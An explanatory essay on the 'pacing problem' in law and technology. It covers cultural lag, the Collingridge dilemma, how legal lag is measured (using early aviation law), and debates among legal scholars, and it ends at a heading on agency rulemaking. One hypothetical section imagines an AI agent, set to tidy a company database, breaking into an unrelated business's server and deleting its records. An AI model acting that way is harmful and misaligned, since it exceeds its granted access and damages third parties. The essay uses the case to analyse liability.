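# The Pacing Problem: Whether Law Can Keep Up with Frontier AI

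## What the pacing problem is and how a legal lag is measured

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than legislatures, agencies and courts can adapt the law to it. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) used the term to mean both that science and technology have sped up in recent decades and that legal oversight of them has slowed. Either change alone could open a gap. Later writers often describe only the gap. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), for example, defines the pacing problem as a structural inability of legal institutions to keep up, and cites generative AI, many of whose risks became apparent only after the systems were in wide use.

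Much of the current argument concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can draft contracts, write software and answer medical questions. Because newer models keep surpassing older ones, a rule that describes the most capable models now may describe ordinary ones next year.

### The kinds of law

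A statute is a law that a legislature passes. It can create new duties and authorities, but it needs a majority and a place on a crowded agenda. An agency rule is a binding rule that fills in the detail of a statute. A regulator writes it and has to stay within the power the legislature granted on that subject. A court decision applies existing law to a dispute between particular parties. Courts can apply the law to a new technology without waiting for a legislature, but only once somebody sues or prosecutes.

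An EU regulation is the European Union's nearest equivalent to a federal statute. The European Commission proposes it, the European Parliament and the Council of national ministers normally both have to agree, and it then directly binds people and companies in every member state. Statutes and EU regulations are hard law, which a state can enforce. Guidelines, codes of practice and company pledges are soft law, which is not legally binding. Soft law can appear within weeks, so counting it makes governments look much quicker.

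Lawmakers need to understand the facts as well as act quickly. In the introduction to the volume by Marchant and colleagues, Andrew Askland observes that legislators, regulators and judges all apply principles to facts, and that they do it badly when they misunderstand the facts. Askland gives the example of privacy, where drafters write rules for current information technology and practices then change until the wording no longer covers them.

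### Cultural lag and the Collingridge dilemma

The worry that institutions change more slowly than machines is older than the phrase "pacing problem". In 1922 the American sociologist William F. Ogburn called this delay cultural lag. He distinguished material culture (houses, factories, machines) from the customs, laws and institutions through which people adjust to it. Material culture usually changes first, and until the adjustment follows, people live under arrangements suited to earlier conditions.

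Ogburn's main test was industrial accidents in the United States. Under the common law, an injured worker had to sue and show that the employer was at fault. This was tolerable while tools were simple and accidents few, but factories and railways changed those conditions. No accident statistics existed for the early years, so Ogburn applied a 1913 death rate of about one per thousand workers a year to the 3.5 million men in industrial occupations in 1870, which gave an estimate of 3,500 deaths a year. From this and figures on coal, iron and railways, Ogburn concluded that the country had needed workmen's compensation, which pays the injured without a lawsuit over fault, since some point between 1850 and 1870. Most of the industrial states had it by 1915, a lag of about half a century.

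The end date in that calculation is on record, but the start date depends on a judgement about when a law was needed. That judgement gives a twenty-year range and rests partly on an accident rate from four decades later. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* reports that critics attacked the concept as subjective, and it attributes the concept's long appeal to the way it let social scientists look impartial while they took sides. Any modern estimate of how late a law was depends on the same kind of judgement.

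Cultural lag is a broader idea than the pacing problem, since Ogburn applied it to families, trade unions and taxes as well as to law. It is also milder, because Ogburn argued only that adjustment comes late. The strong form of the pacing problem adds that law never catches up, because the technology has changed again by the time the law is updated.

The Collingridge dilemma, which the British technology scholar David Collingridge set out in 1980, is a different problem. Early in a technology's life, society could control it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", in a passage quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, restates this as a tension between knowledge and control. People learn about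 a technology's effects by building it, selling it and using it at scale, and the same process creates groups with an interest in keeping it.

If a legislature could pass any bill in a week, Ogburn's lag would shrink. Germany had workmen's compensation in 1884, so the American states had a working model for a quarter of a century before they copied it, and Ogburn noted that most of their legislatures met only every two years, for short sessions. Some of the lag would remain, because the workers who needed the law were only one class among the voters. Collingridge's dilemma would remain almost unchanged. In a technology's early years, the fast legislature would know no better than a slow one what to forbid. Later it could act as soon as the evidence came in, which would help somewhat, but it would face the same vested interests and the same difficulty removing what people had come to depend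 on.

Collingridge's own remedies therefore have little to do with speed. According to Genus and Stirling, they include keeping several technical options open, so that society does not depend on one, and choosing technologies whose performance suffers little from mistakes.

Writers on law and technology often conflate the pacing problem with Collingridge's dilemma. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes the pacing problem as a collision between slow law and fast innovation, and then finds lawmakers caught between regulating without enough facts and doing nothing. That second problem is Collingridge's dilemma, and passing laws faster would not solve it because lawmakers would still lack the facts they need.

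Regulation of car exhaust lagged behind the technology but involved little of the dilemma. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before regulation began to clean them up, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* recounts, but the pollutants were familiar and control did catch up. The article's hard cases include technological capabilities that are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined. General-purpose AI fits that description fairly well, so there is reason to expect both the lag and the dilemma at once.

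### Where the clock starts and stops

The pacing problem concerns how fast law changes relative to technology, whereas a lag is the time between two dates. A long lag therefore does not prove that a pacing problem exists. A law that arrives fifty years late may work for the next century if the technology has stabilized, while a two-year lag may be too long if the technology has changed radically in the meantime. Lags can at least be measured, although the word refers to several different intervals.

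| Term | The clock starts at | The clock stops at |
|---|---|---|
| Enactment lag | the technology's stated start date | the first binding law made for it |
| Drafting time | the formal proposal of a law or rule | its adoption |
| Application lag | the adoption of a law | the date on which its duties bind |
| Revision lag | a change that makes a rule outdated | the amendment of that rule |
| Regulatory delay | the point at which a technology is feasible | legal permission to use it |

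When people say that law is slow, they usually mean the enactment lag, and its start date is the least clearly defined part of the measurement. Feasibility, the date when the technology first worked, is fairly easy to establish and gives the longest lag, but that lag includes years in which there was almost nothing to regulate. Starting at mass adoption leaves those years out but requires choosing a threshold, such as a million users or a tenth of households. Starting at documented harm usually gives a shorter lag and is probably closest to what critics mean by "late". However, it assumes that law should wait for harm, and it depends on somebody keeping records, a problem Ogburn faced with the factories.

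*RegTech and Predictive Lawmaking* (Bagby and Packin, 2021) measures the lag from when a "regulable activity" becomes detectable to when there is an effective regulatory response. Identifying both points takes judgement, especially deciding whether a response is "effective". The paper's list of reasons for the delay is useful because few of them are slowness in the ordinary sense. Agencies compete over jurisdiction, or lack the expertise or statutory authority to act. Congress may not want to regulate at all, and a lag caused by unwillingness is poor evidence that lawmaking cannot go faster.

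Part of the interval passes before anyone in government knows there is something to respond to. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which deals with AI in robots and other physical machines, treats this as an observational lag and proposes to measure it by how long reports take to arrive. Next come an institutional lag, which lasts until authorities respond, and a distributive lag, during which gains and losses spread through society. The paper proposes indicators for all three and leaves the measuring to pilot projects.

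The end date of a lag can also be defined in several ways. A proposal shows that a government has noticed the issue, but it binds nobody. Histories tend to use the date a law was adopted. The law may not apply until months or years later, since lawmakers often allow time to prepare, and the first inspection or fine may come later still. For a technology that keeps changing, the date the law is revised can matter more than any of these. *Law Proofing the Future* notes that the drafters of the US Copyright Act of 1976 tried to use technology-neutral wording, but home video recorders and digital streaming still produced disputes they had not foreseen.

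Drafting time is the easiest of the five to measure, because official records normally hold both dates. It is also the easiest to misread, because it leaves out the years before anyone proposed anything.

Regulatory delay is the opposite of the other lags, because the product waits for the regulator. An effective medicine that is still awaiting approval is delayed. Lag can arise with products that need no approval, such as an app that anyone may release. A legislature can eliminate the enactment lag for a class of future products by requiring permission in advance, but this introduces delay.

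### Aviation as a worked example

Early aviation shows how much a measured lag can depend on the choice of dates. The usual figure for American law's lag is 23 years, from the Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903 to the Air Commerce Act of 1926. Schamel's *FAA History* dates the flight to 17 December 1903, and the official chronology of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) records that President Calvin Coolidge signed the Act on 20 May 1926. The interval is therefore 22 years and five months.

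For much of that time there was little to regulate. Schamel notes that most flying before 1914 was sport for the wealthy. The first regularly scheduled airline to use aeroplanes, between St Petersburg and Tampa in Florida, ran only for the first three months of 1914. Counting from then gives a lag of a little over 12 years. According to the FAA chronology, the first year-round scheduled passenger service wholly over the US mainland began on 1 March 1925. If regular passenger traffic is what creates the need for a law, the lag is under 15 months.

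| Years counted from | To wartime licences (28 February 1918) | To the Air Commerce Act (20 May 1926) | To the first regulations (31 December 1926) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First powered flight, December 1903 | 14.2 | 22.4 | 23.0 |
| First scheduled airline, January 1914 | 4.2 | 12.4 | 13.0 |
| First year-round mainland passenger service, March 1925 | none (licences came first) | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The wartime licences are hard to classify. A presidential proclamation of February 1918 authorised a joint Army and Navy board to license civilian flyers. The proclamation, which described this as a security measure, lapsed in July 1919. It was binding and about aircraft, so on a strict reading it ends the enactment lag eight years before the Act. Most people would say it was not the kind of law they were asking about.

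The 1926 Act left the detailed duties to regulations, and the first of these took effect on 31 December, an application lag of a little over seven months. Even then, pilots, owners and mechanics who applied for their licences in time could carry on as before until 1 July 1927. The first federal pilot licence was issued on 6 April 1927. The FAA's *The First Federal Aviation Regulator* recounts that it went to William MacCracken, the official in charge of the new system, after Orville Wright turned it down. The first general amendments had already taken effect on 22 March, 81 days after the original regulations. Among other things, they added a limited licence for pilots who carried passengers within ten miles of their base while building up flying hours. That is fast, although the missing licence class may have been a flaw in the original regulations rather than a case of events overtaking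 them.

Other governments legislated sooner. Britain had a fuller aviation bill but found no time to pass it. Then aeroplanes flew over the crowds at the University Boat Race and at a flying meeting at Hendon, and an accident in Paris killed the French Minister of War. Parliament responded in 1911 with a much shorter Act. Hansard (1911), the record of parliamentary debates, shows that the central clause, as it stood on 30 May, let a Secretary of State ban flying over set areas to protect the public. The lag is about seven and a half years if counted from the Wrights' flight, but only weeks if counted from the Paris accident.

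The 1911 Act did not license anyone, however. Licensing came with regulations that Winston Churchill made under the Air Navigation Acts 1911 to 1919. The regulations, published in The Gazette, the British government's official journal, covered registration, the licensing of personnel and certificates of airworthiness for passenger aircraft. They date from 1919 at the earliest, sixteen years after the first flight. New Zealand acted slightly earlier, setting a fine of £100 for flying without a certificate in its *Aviation Act 1918*.

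Russia followed the same order as Britain. Instructions of 1912 to 1914 covered only restricted areas and a ban on crossing the borders, according to the Presidential Library's *The first legislative act in the field of the Russian air law*. The Soviet government signed a general decree on air travel on 17 January 1921, and its registration and certificate rules took effect on 1 March. The enactment lag was therefore 17 years, and the application lag was six weeks.

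New Zealand introduced its first general licensing rules for aeroplanes about 15 years after their invention, Britain after about 16, Soviet Russia after 17 and the United States after 23. The speed of the technology cannot explain these differences, but politics explains some of the American lag. Aviation industry leaders wanted federal rules because they believed the aeroplane could not reach its commercial potential without them, the FAA wrote in 2012. Their opponents distrusted government interference or preferred to leave the matter to the states, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, and Coolidge appointed a board to study the question before Congress acted. Part of the American lag therefore reflects disagreement over whether the federal government should regulate flying at all, and changing the start date would not separate this from slow procedure.

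## The argument in legal scholarship that law falls behind technology, and its critics

In 1986 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, warned in a report on intellectual property that technological change was "now outpacing the legal structure that governs the system". In 2011 the American law professor Gary Marchant turned this complaint into an argument about law in general, in a chapter of a volume he edited with Allenby and Herkert.

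The argument is that technology grows exponentially, while legislators write statutes as though the facts behind them will stay the same. Legislatures, agencies and courts are also taking longer to revise the law. Marchant concludes that some technologies are governed by obsolete rules and others by no meaningful rules. Critics have disputed every step, although several accept more of the argument than they first appear to.

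### Is technology accelerating?

Marchant supports the claim about technology mostly with growth figures. Some of the doubling times below are Marchant's own, and the others follow from the growth figures in the chapter.

| What grew | Marchant's figures | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Internet hosts | 213 in 1981, 541,677,360 in 2008 | about 15 months |
| DNA sequences in the GenBank database | 606 in 1982, 108,431,692 in 2009 | about 19 months |
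| US nanotechnology patents | about 45 in 1990, about 500 in 2002 | about 3.5 years |
| Patent applications worldwide | growth of 4.7% a year, 1995 to 2005 | about 15 years |
| Scientific journals | doubling time over 250 years | about 15 years |
| "Important discoveries" | doubling time over 250 years | about 20 years |

The fastest rows measure machines and data, while the slow rows come closer to measuring new ideas. A doubling every 20 years is growth of about 3.5% a year. If that rate has held for 250 years, legislators in 1850 faced the same percentage growth as legislators in 2000. But far more discoveries are made each year now than in 1850, and a legislature has a limited number of sitting days. This seems a better version of the premise than the one about exponential curves, because lawmakers' workload can keep growing even if the growth rate has not recently risen.

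Larry Downes wrote in a 2009 book that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally", which he called the law of disruption. Adam Thierer, a policy writer who favours light regulation, quotes him in The Bridge (2018).

The claim that law falls behind technology compares two rates of change, but it is hard to see what unit would measure the growth of law. Bennett Moses (2007), an Australian legal scholar, objects in *Recurring Dilemmas* that the metaphor of a race assumes law and technology are each at a measurable stage of progress, and that people who use it seldom explain why it fits. In her view, a technology affects law directly when it lets people do something they could not do before. In vitro fertilisation did this by producing embryos outside the body, which people could then store, destroy or fight over in court. The electric can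 opener saved time but required no change in the law, and a chip with twice as many transistors is, in itself, more like the can opener.

Defenders of the premise can answer that falling costs eventually produce new conduct. Thierer notes that the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from over $100 million to under $1,000 in two decades, and that people can now test their genes at home. Genetic testing raised new legal questions, and Bennett Moses lists several, including whether a doctor must warn a patient's relatives. Thierer adds that chips, sensors and networks became cheaper together, so inventors can keep combining them. Growth in components therefore makes new conduct more likely, but one cannot predict how much from the figures for components.

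Kolacz and Quintavalla, in *The Conduit between Technological Change and Regulation* (2018), argue that new conduct rarely leads to regulation until it has changed society. One of their examples is the Dutch drainage windmill. As these mills multiplied, they lifted too much water into the storage basins, and the surrounding farms risked flooding. In 1444 the water authority of Delfland made matters worse by decreeing that drainage mills should run whenever there was enough wind. Owners of high and low land disputed the water level. The regional authorities then enlarged the sluices and began to require permits, and in 1562 Delfland fixed the level by decree. Dutch wind turbines followed a similar course in the 1970s, when environmental rules came a few years after the state began promoting the turbines.

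The evidence for this is thin. Kolacz and Quintavalla chose three subjects (money, windmills and data storage) and deliberately left out laws that legislators pass early out of fear of a technology, which are the laws most likely to contradict them. For instance, they treat the printing press as a case of law moving slowly because, apart from an early Venetian measure, there was no copyright legislation until the eighteenth century. But censorship came much sooner. *Law Proofing the Future* recounts how the Catholic Church demanded prior approval of new books, and how the English Crown licensed printers and punished unlicensed ones.

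Even if Kolacz and Quintavalla are right, their finding mostly changes the date from which to count a lag, and doesn't show that lawmakers have enough time. Drainage mills spread over generations, but Kolacz and Quintavalla themselves note that WhatsApp wiped out telephone companies' revenue from text messages within a single quarter. A legislature that waits until such a rapid social change is visible has very little time to act.

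### Statutes and changing facts

Marchant gives the 1990 amendment of the US Clean Air Act as a textbook example of a statute that took no account of change. To force states to meet the health standard for ozone, then 0.12 parts per million averaged over one hour, Congress imposed heavier duties on states the further their air was from that figure. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review the standard every five years. In 1997 the agency changed both the limit and the way of measuring it, so the scale of duties no longer made sense, and extensive litigation followed.

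This happened because Congress had tied one part of the statute to a number that another part required an agency to reconsider, not because of any new technology. A faster legislature could have repaired the damage sooner, but more careful drafting might have prevented it even at the usual pace of legislation.

The Delaney Clause is a better example. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, when scientists thought carcinogens were rare and the food industry could remove them completely. Research soon suggested that at least half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses, and that almost every additive contained traces of a possible carcinogen. The Food and Drug Administration and the EPA tried to exempt trivial risks. The courts repeatedly stopped them, ruling that only Congress could change the clause, and Congress did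 not update it until 1996.

Marchant dates the new science to soon after 1958 without naming a year, so the revision lag was somewhat under 38 years. The agencies had noticed the problem and had a solution, but the statute's wording did not allow them to use it, and only Congress could change the statute. Slow learning therefore does not explain the delay.

Bennett Moses (2003), Marchant's most careful critic, largely agrees on this point. *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* explains that courts cannot give a statute a meaning its words don't support. Suppose a statute makes the driver of a horse-drawn carriage pay for any injury to a pedestrian. The statute's purpose may apply equally well to cars, but a court probably could not apply the statute itself to them. If the same rule came from earlier court decisions, judges could extend it to cars by analogy.

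Bennett Moses also gives a real example, a 1995 statute in the Australian state of Victoria that regulated fertility treatment by defining it as the transfer of eggs, sperm or embryos into "the body of a woman". An artificial womb would fall outside the whole Act. Careful drafters can reduce ordinary vagueness, for instance by stating whether a bicycle counts as a vehicle, but they cannot provide for something nobody has yet imagined. Bennett Moses therefore doubts that technology-neutral wording can solve the problem.

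How badly a statute ages also depends on whether it is a rule, such as a speed limit, or a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. *Law Proofing the Future* draws on the legal economist Louis Kaplow to explain the trade-off. Rules take more work to make, because the lawmaker has to settle their content in advance, while standards take more work to apply, because somebody has to settle it later. The Delaney Clause was a very strict rule. If Congress had instead banned additives in "unsafe" amounts, the agencies could probably have followed the science without a new statute, although food companies would have been less certain about what they could sell. So the premise holds well for detailed rules and much less well for broad standards.

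### Are legislatures, agencies and courts slowing down?

Marchant argues that legislatures can take up only a few of the issues before them and often need a crisis to act on any one. They may then not return to the subject for decades. By 2008, every major US environmental statute was overdue for renewal by Congress. Agencies have to produce more and more analysis to satisfy Congress and survive court review. According to the ossification thesis, these added procedural duties have made US rulemaking slow and rare, though Marchant concedes that scholars dispute the extent and causes of ossification. Courts follow precedents that may be centuries old, and a single case can take years to reach a final appeal.

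Much of this shows that institutions are slow without showing that they are getting slower. The claim about agencies describes a trend, and the overdue environmental statutes may point to one, but the remarks about courts would have been just as true in 1900.

Marchant's main example of slow courts is the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft. In 2001 a federal appeals court was judging conduct that was six years old, and remarked that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry". The judges worried that any remedy would apply to a market that no longer existed. According to The Bridge, competition from Firefox and Chrome made the government's action pointless, so the government settled for far less than it had wanted. But Microsoft and the government reached their settlement in 2001, before either browser was released (Firefox in 2004 and Chrome in 2008).

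Congress passed the antitrust statute in 1890, and judges could still apply its general terms to web browsers. The case took years because the courts had to establish the facts and decide what to do about them. It is decent evidence that litigation can be too slow to provide a useful remedy, but it does not show that the statute was obsolete.

Bennett Moses's main objection to this part of the argument is that courts change the law as well as legislatures. A parliament can ignore a new technology indefinitely, but a court cannot refuse a dispute because nobody has decided one like it before. In 1955 an English court had to decide when a contract accepted by telex began. Telex was instantaneous, like the telephone, and written, like a letter, and the law had different rules for each. The court chose the telephone rule, which settled the question without a statute. In 1815, 88 years before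 the Wright brothers took off, another English court considered one of the main legal questions about flight and reasoned that a landowner's rights could not extend so far upwards that every passing balloon trespassed.

Even so, Bennett Moses calls the common law "slow" and "piecemeal". Judges see one dispute at a time, hear only the facts that the parties bring them, and must fit any change into accepted principles. They could decide whether a pilot had trespassed, but they could not have set up the licensing systems introduced for aviation after the First World War.

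Marchant's example of the Delaney Clause is enough to show that an outdated statute can survive for decades after experts have recognised the problem, but it cannot show how often this happens. Marchant picked the cases because the law had failed in them, and nobody in this debate has measured the rate of failure, for example by taking a random sample of technology statutes and counting how many became outdated. Marchant describes the examples as anecdotal and also quotes many experts in nanotechnology, genetics and computing who say that the law is behind, which shows that the belief is widespread.

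People have long said that law falls behind technology. Bennett Moses finds the same metaphors in writing about railways, IVF, computers and the internet. The gap may be permanent, or perhaps the law usually catches up and people then make the same complaint about the next technology. American lawyers could already buy two treatises on railway law by 1858, and people no longer complain that the law lags behind railways.

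### Four problems instead of one gap

Marchant says several fields, including assisted reproduction, genetic testing and internet privacy, grew up in a "legal void". Bennett Moses replies that all conduct is already subject to law. Killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly invented device, and the existing rules of the road apply to the latest car. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes mocked a Vermont justice of the peace who felt unable to decide a case about a butter churn because there was no law of churns.

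This objection corrects an exaggeration, but a general duty not to injure people does not provide for inspections of fertility clinics or set qualifications for their staff. Bennett Moses accepts this, and the 2007 article divides the complaint that law has not kept up into four problems.

| Problem | What has gone wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Need for special rules | People can do something new that society wants to ban, license or encourage | Safety rules for IVF clinics |
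| Uncertainty | It is unclear how existing rules apply to the new conduct | Whether software is a good or a service |
| Over- or under-inclusion | A rule covers new conduct it should leave alone, or misses conduct it should cover | Evidence rules that kept computer print-outs out of court |
| Obsolescence | The conduct has died out, the reason for the rule has gone, or enforcement has become too costly | A 1992 royalty scheme for digital recorders, which missed copying on ordinary computers |

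These problems need different solutions. In *Davis v. Davis*, a Tennessee divorce case, the problem was uncertainty about whether the law should treat the couple's frozen embryos as children or as property. The trial judge treated them as children and awarded them to the wife. An appeal court gave the couple joint control. The state's supreme court then held that embryos were neither persons nor property, and balanced the two parties' interests. The courts settled the case without a new statute, although controversy continued.

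American railway law had a problem of over-inclusion. In 1842 a court held that railway workers accepted the risks of the job, partly because it thought workers were best placed to prevent accidents. Power brakes and automatic couplers later gave the companies much more control over safety, but the defence that workers had accepted the risks gave them little reason to buy the equipment. Of the 94,787 new freight cars in the United States in 1890, only 16,287, or about 17%, had train brakes. Congress made such devices compulsory in 1893 and took the defence away from companies that did not use them. The defence was part of the accident law whose replacement Ogburn timed.

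Paternity testing made a California law obsolete. Under an 1872 provision, a husband who lived with his wife and was not impotent was conclusively presumed to be the father of her child, which made some sense when nobody could test for paternity. Courts began to accept blood tests as evidence in the 1930s, but the legislature didn't change the provision until 1980. The lag was more than 40 years, though a legislature might also have had family-policy reasons for keeping the presumption.

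Marchant's cases differ under this classification. The Delaney Clause became over-inclusive as science changed. The ozone provisions became obsolete because an agency changed a standard. The Microsoft case fits none of the four categories, because the statute was clear enough and still served its purpose.

Marchant's chapter repeats Bennett Moses's list of four problems without disputing it. The two disagree mainly about whether the problems are symptoms of a single, widening gap, as Marchant believes. Bennett Moses doubts that "keeping up" is one quantity that can be measured. Her classification does not refute the claim that the situation is getting worse. All four problems could become more frequent if inventions make new kinds of conduct possible more often, but neither Marchant nor Bennett Moses counts how often the problems occur.

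Crootof and Ard (2021) later distinguished three kinds of legal uncertainty in *Structuring Techlaw*. Application uncertainty concerns whether and how existing law applies. Normative uncertainty arises when the law may no longer achieve its aims, and covers much of what Bennett Moses calls over- and under-inclusion. Institutional uncertainty concerns which court, agency or legislature has the authority and competence to decide. Bennett Moses's four problems do not include institutional uncertainty, which can itself cause delay when several bodies wait for one another to act.

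### The case for leaving it to the common law

*Law Proofing the Future* starts from the point that all conduct is subject to law and recommends relying on general doctrines such as contract, negligence and fraud. It argues that these doctrines already cover most harms from new technology, and that legislators who write special statutes in a hurry tend to do damage. Defamation law, for example, can apply to a chatbot's statements because a publisher can be liable for a false statement it didn't compose. In 1983 a Georgia court considered a libel claim over a telephone directory's misprint of a repair shop's slogan. On the same principle, a company can be liable if it learns that its model is spreading a falsehood about somebody and lets it continue.

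The article's main historical example is the elevator. Courts applied ordinary negligence law, requiring owners to build and maintain elevators with reasonable care. Legislatures then added detailed rules of varying quality. Many states prohibited anyone under eighteen from operating an elevator that travelled faster than 200 feet a minute. A 1919 New York statute barred women from working as elevator operators before 7 a.m. Minnesota required licensed attendants only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

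One of the cases the article cites, however, counts against its thesis. In 1895 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin dismissed a claim over an allegedly faulty lift because the plaintiff had no contract with the manufacturer. The common law already had a rule that covered the new technology, but strict product liability, which the article proposes as one way to handle opaque AI systems, developed only in the mid-twentieth century. Even when existing law covers a new technology, it can take decades to arrive at the rule that people later consider right.

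The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is stronger evidence that hasty legislation does harm. Congress passed it in 1986 against hackers who broke into sensitive computers, and in 1996 extended it to practically any machine connected to the internet. The Act penalised anyone who exceeded "authorized access". Once office workers had computers, checking private email at work against company policy was arguably a crime. Courts disagreed for years about what the phrase meant, until the Supreme Court ruled six to three in 2021 that it covers people who obtain information they have no right to see, but not people who misuse information they are allowed to see.

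This example supports Marchant as well. Computer use changed while the statute did not, and 25 years passed between the widening of the Act and the ruling that narrowed it. *Law Proofing the Future* uses the pacing problem as one reason not to legislate, because agencies and legislatures that cannot revise their rules in time should not write detailed ones. It agrees with Marchant about how slow these institutions are but draws the opposite conclusion about what to do.

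The article is less convincing about harms that a lawsuit cannot repair. Negligence law mostly compensates people after a loss. It requires a victim who can identify the cause and a defendant who can afford to pay, and it deters a company less when the possible damage far exceeds its assets. The article's position is also less absolute than its title suggests, since it concedes that new technology "very often" requires legal innovation, though usually only to clarify how existing law applies.

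### Who gains from the story

Scholars who study science and society sometimes call the pacing story "law lag". They object that it favours technology developers, because if technology advances by itself and law can only react, developers choose the direction and lawmakers deal with the side effects.

*CRISPR Democracy*, a 2015 essay on gene editing by Sheila Jasanoff, Krishanu Saha and Benjamin Hurlbut in Issues in Science and Technology, makes a closely related argument. Technologies, they write, "govern lives as surely as law does", because they change which choices seem normal or affordable. Law also influences technology long before anyone asks for safety rules. Patent law gives inventors the prospect of large royalties, and under American law researchers are expected to commercialise publicly funded discoveries that have economic potential. The US National Institutes of Health kept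 the right to step in over patents from its grants, but has never used it. On this view, legal choices had already helped to decide which treatments were worth developing, so it makes little sense to say that gene editing came first and law followed.

That is a good objection to the image of law and technology as separate runners in a race, but it is weaker against the complaint that safety law comes late, because a patent on a gene therapy does not show whether the therapy is safe. Laws on ownership can cover a technology before laws on harm do, and may make those later laws harder to pass by creating companies with a great deal to lose.

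The essay also gives evidence that developers benefit when no legislation is passed. After the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, many American biomedical scientists successfully used self-regulation to avoid what they saw as premature legislation. Thierer acknowledges this appeal in The Bridge, suggesting that, for advocates of innovation, the pacing problem may look more like a "pacing benefit", and he recommends soft law in place of older forms of regulation. Marchant, however, uses the pacing problem to argue that legal institutions should become faster, and a regulator can use it to ask for more staff and wider powers.

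Who gains from a delay depends on what is allowed in the meantime. Crootof and Ard distinguish a permissive approach, under which people may use a technology until a lawmaker restricts it, from a precautionary one, under which they may not use it until a lawmaker permits it. Under the permissive approach, those whom the technology harms have to organise and demand a rule. Under the precautionary approach, those who expect to profit have to do so, and the delay becomes a regulatory delay. A few large companies can usually organise more easily than many people who have each lost a little, so mistakes that hurt the companies tend to get attention sooner.

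Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut do not regard all slowness in law as failure. Europe recognized a right to have search engines remove outdated personal information only after some twenty years of growing internet traffic. Marchant would probably call that a lag. Writing in Issues in Science and Technology, they present it as an example of people learning from experience, because users in the 1990s could not have foreseen what a permanent record of their lives would be like. Collingridge's dilemma includes the same problem, that a technology's effects are hard to foresee early on.

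### An AI agent that harms a stranger

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on a computer without asking for approval at each step, to tidy its customer database. The agent gets into an unrelated business's server and deletes records there. That business loses a week's trade, and it has no contract with the company or the agent's developer.

Society needs special rules if it wants to prevent such accidents as well as compensate for them. A legislature might require developers to keep logs of what agents do, or require companies that use agents to carry insurance. A court can order one defendant to pay but cannot create an insurance scheme for an industry, so the enactment lag is the right measure for this part of the problem.

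Uncertainty arises as soon as the victim looks for somebody to sue. The company may have supervised the agent carelessly, or the developer may have designed it badly, or the deletion may have come from an interaction that neither could foresee. In 2007 Bennett Moses was already asking whether "intelligent" software might count as a person that others could sue. *Law Proofing the Future* thinks that existing doctrine works well wherever a human act or omission caused the harm, and it lists several options for the remaining cases:

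- Courts could leave the loss with the victim and let private insurance cover it.
- They could impose strict liability, so that the victim need not prove fault.
- They could presume carelessness when an accident is of a kind that seldom happens without it, under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur*.

The presumption has already helped in software cases. In 2013 a federal court let claims over suddenly accelerating Toyota cars go ahead even though the plaintiffs' expert could not identify a precise bug. The article presents this range of options as a sign that the law is ready. But it leaves the business with the deleted records uncertain, because the options lead to different winners and nobody knows which option a court will choose.

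Under-inclusion is also likely. The deleted records may be covered, since New York's highest court extended the tort of conversion, or wrongful taking of property, to digital property in 2007. The lost trade is harder to recover, because the strict liability that the article discusses is for physical injuries, and American courts are generally reluctant to compensate strangers for purely financial loss caused by negligence. A standard definition of a defective product also depends on its condition when the seller sold or distributed it, which fits poorly if the developer keeps changing the model afterwards. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act could be over-inclusive if prosecutors treated the agent's break-in as the deliberate act of an employee who had only asked for a tidy database.

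Obsolescence is the least advanced of the four problems here. Negligence law compares the defendant with a reasonable person, which assumes that a person's decision led to the harm. That assumption still holds for this agent, because people built it and set it to work, but it becomes less useful as people make fewer of the decisions in between. *Law Proofing the Future* describes a replacement test proposed by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, under which an AI system would count as reasonable if it caused less harm than the weighted average for all the humans and AI systems that do the same task. A court would need accident statistics to apply that test, and they may not exist for a new kind of agent.

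The four problems would also end at different times. A rule on logs or insurance would have to come from a legislature or an agency. A judgment in this case could settle who pays, perhaps years before any statute, but it would bind only the courts of one jurisdiction. Product liability could remain a bad fit for financial loss until a court or a legislature changed the rule. There could therefore be several correct answers to how far the law on AI agents had fallen behind, even though all of them measure the delay from the same deletion of records.

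## Statistics on how long legislatures and agencies take

Most US federal rules become final within two years of being proposed, and EU laws from 2019 to 2024 took 20 months on average. Both figures measure only drafting time, and in the slowest US cases more than half of the total time passed before the formal proposal.

Marchant argued, mainly from examples, that US agencies were slowing down. Researchers can check this with counts because the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, dates every proposed and final rule.

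### Notice and comment, and the ossification thesis

US agencies make most important rules through a procedure called notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, accepts comments from anyone, and then publishes a final rule. People harmed by the rule can ask a court to strike it down.

The law professor Thomas McGarity set out the ossification thesis in 1992, taking the word from Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the EPA, who had used it in 1990. McGarity mainly blamed the courts. In the early 1970s the federal appeals court in Washington began to take a "hard look" at new rules. It expected agencies to explain their decisions in detail, justify any departure from past policy and consider alternatives, and it could send a rule back if they had not. Presidents from Nixon onwards added White House review of draft rules, and Congress required further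 analyses. An agency that expects to end up in court spends longer preparing its case or decides not to make the rule at all.

If McGarity is right, then from the mid-1970s on, agencies proposed fewer rules, took longer over them, abandoned more of them and turned to informal guidance instead. Most of the evidence for this came from case studies of rules that had gone badly.

### Interior Department rules, 1950 to 1990

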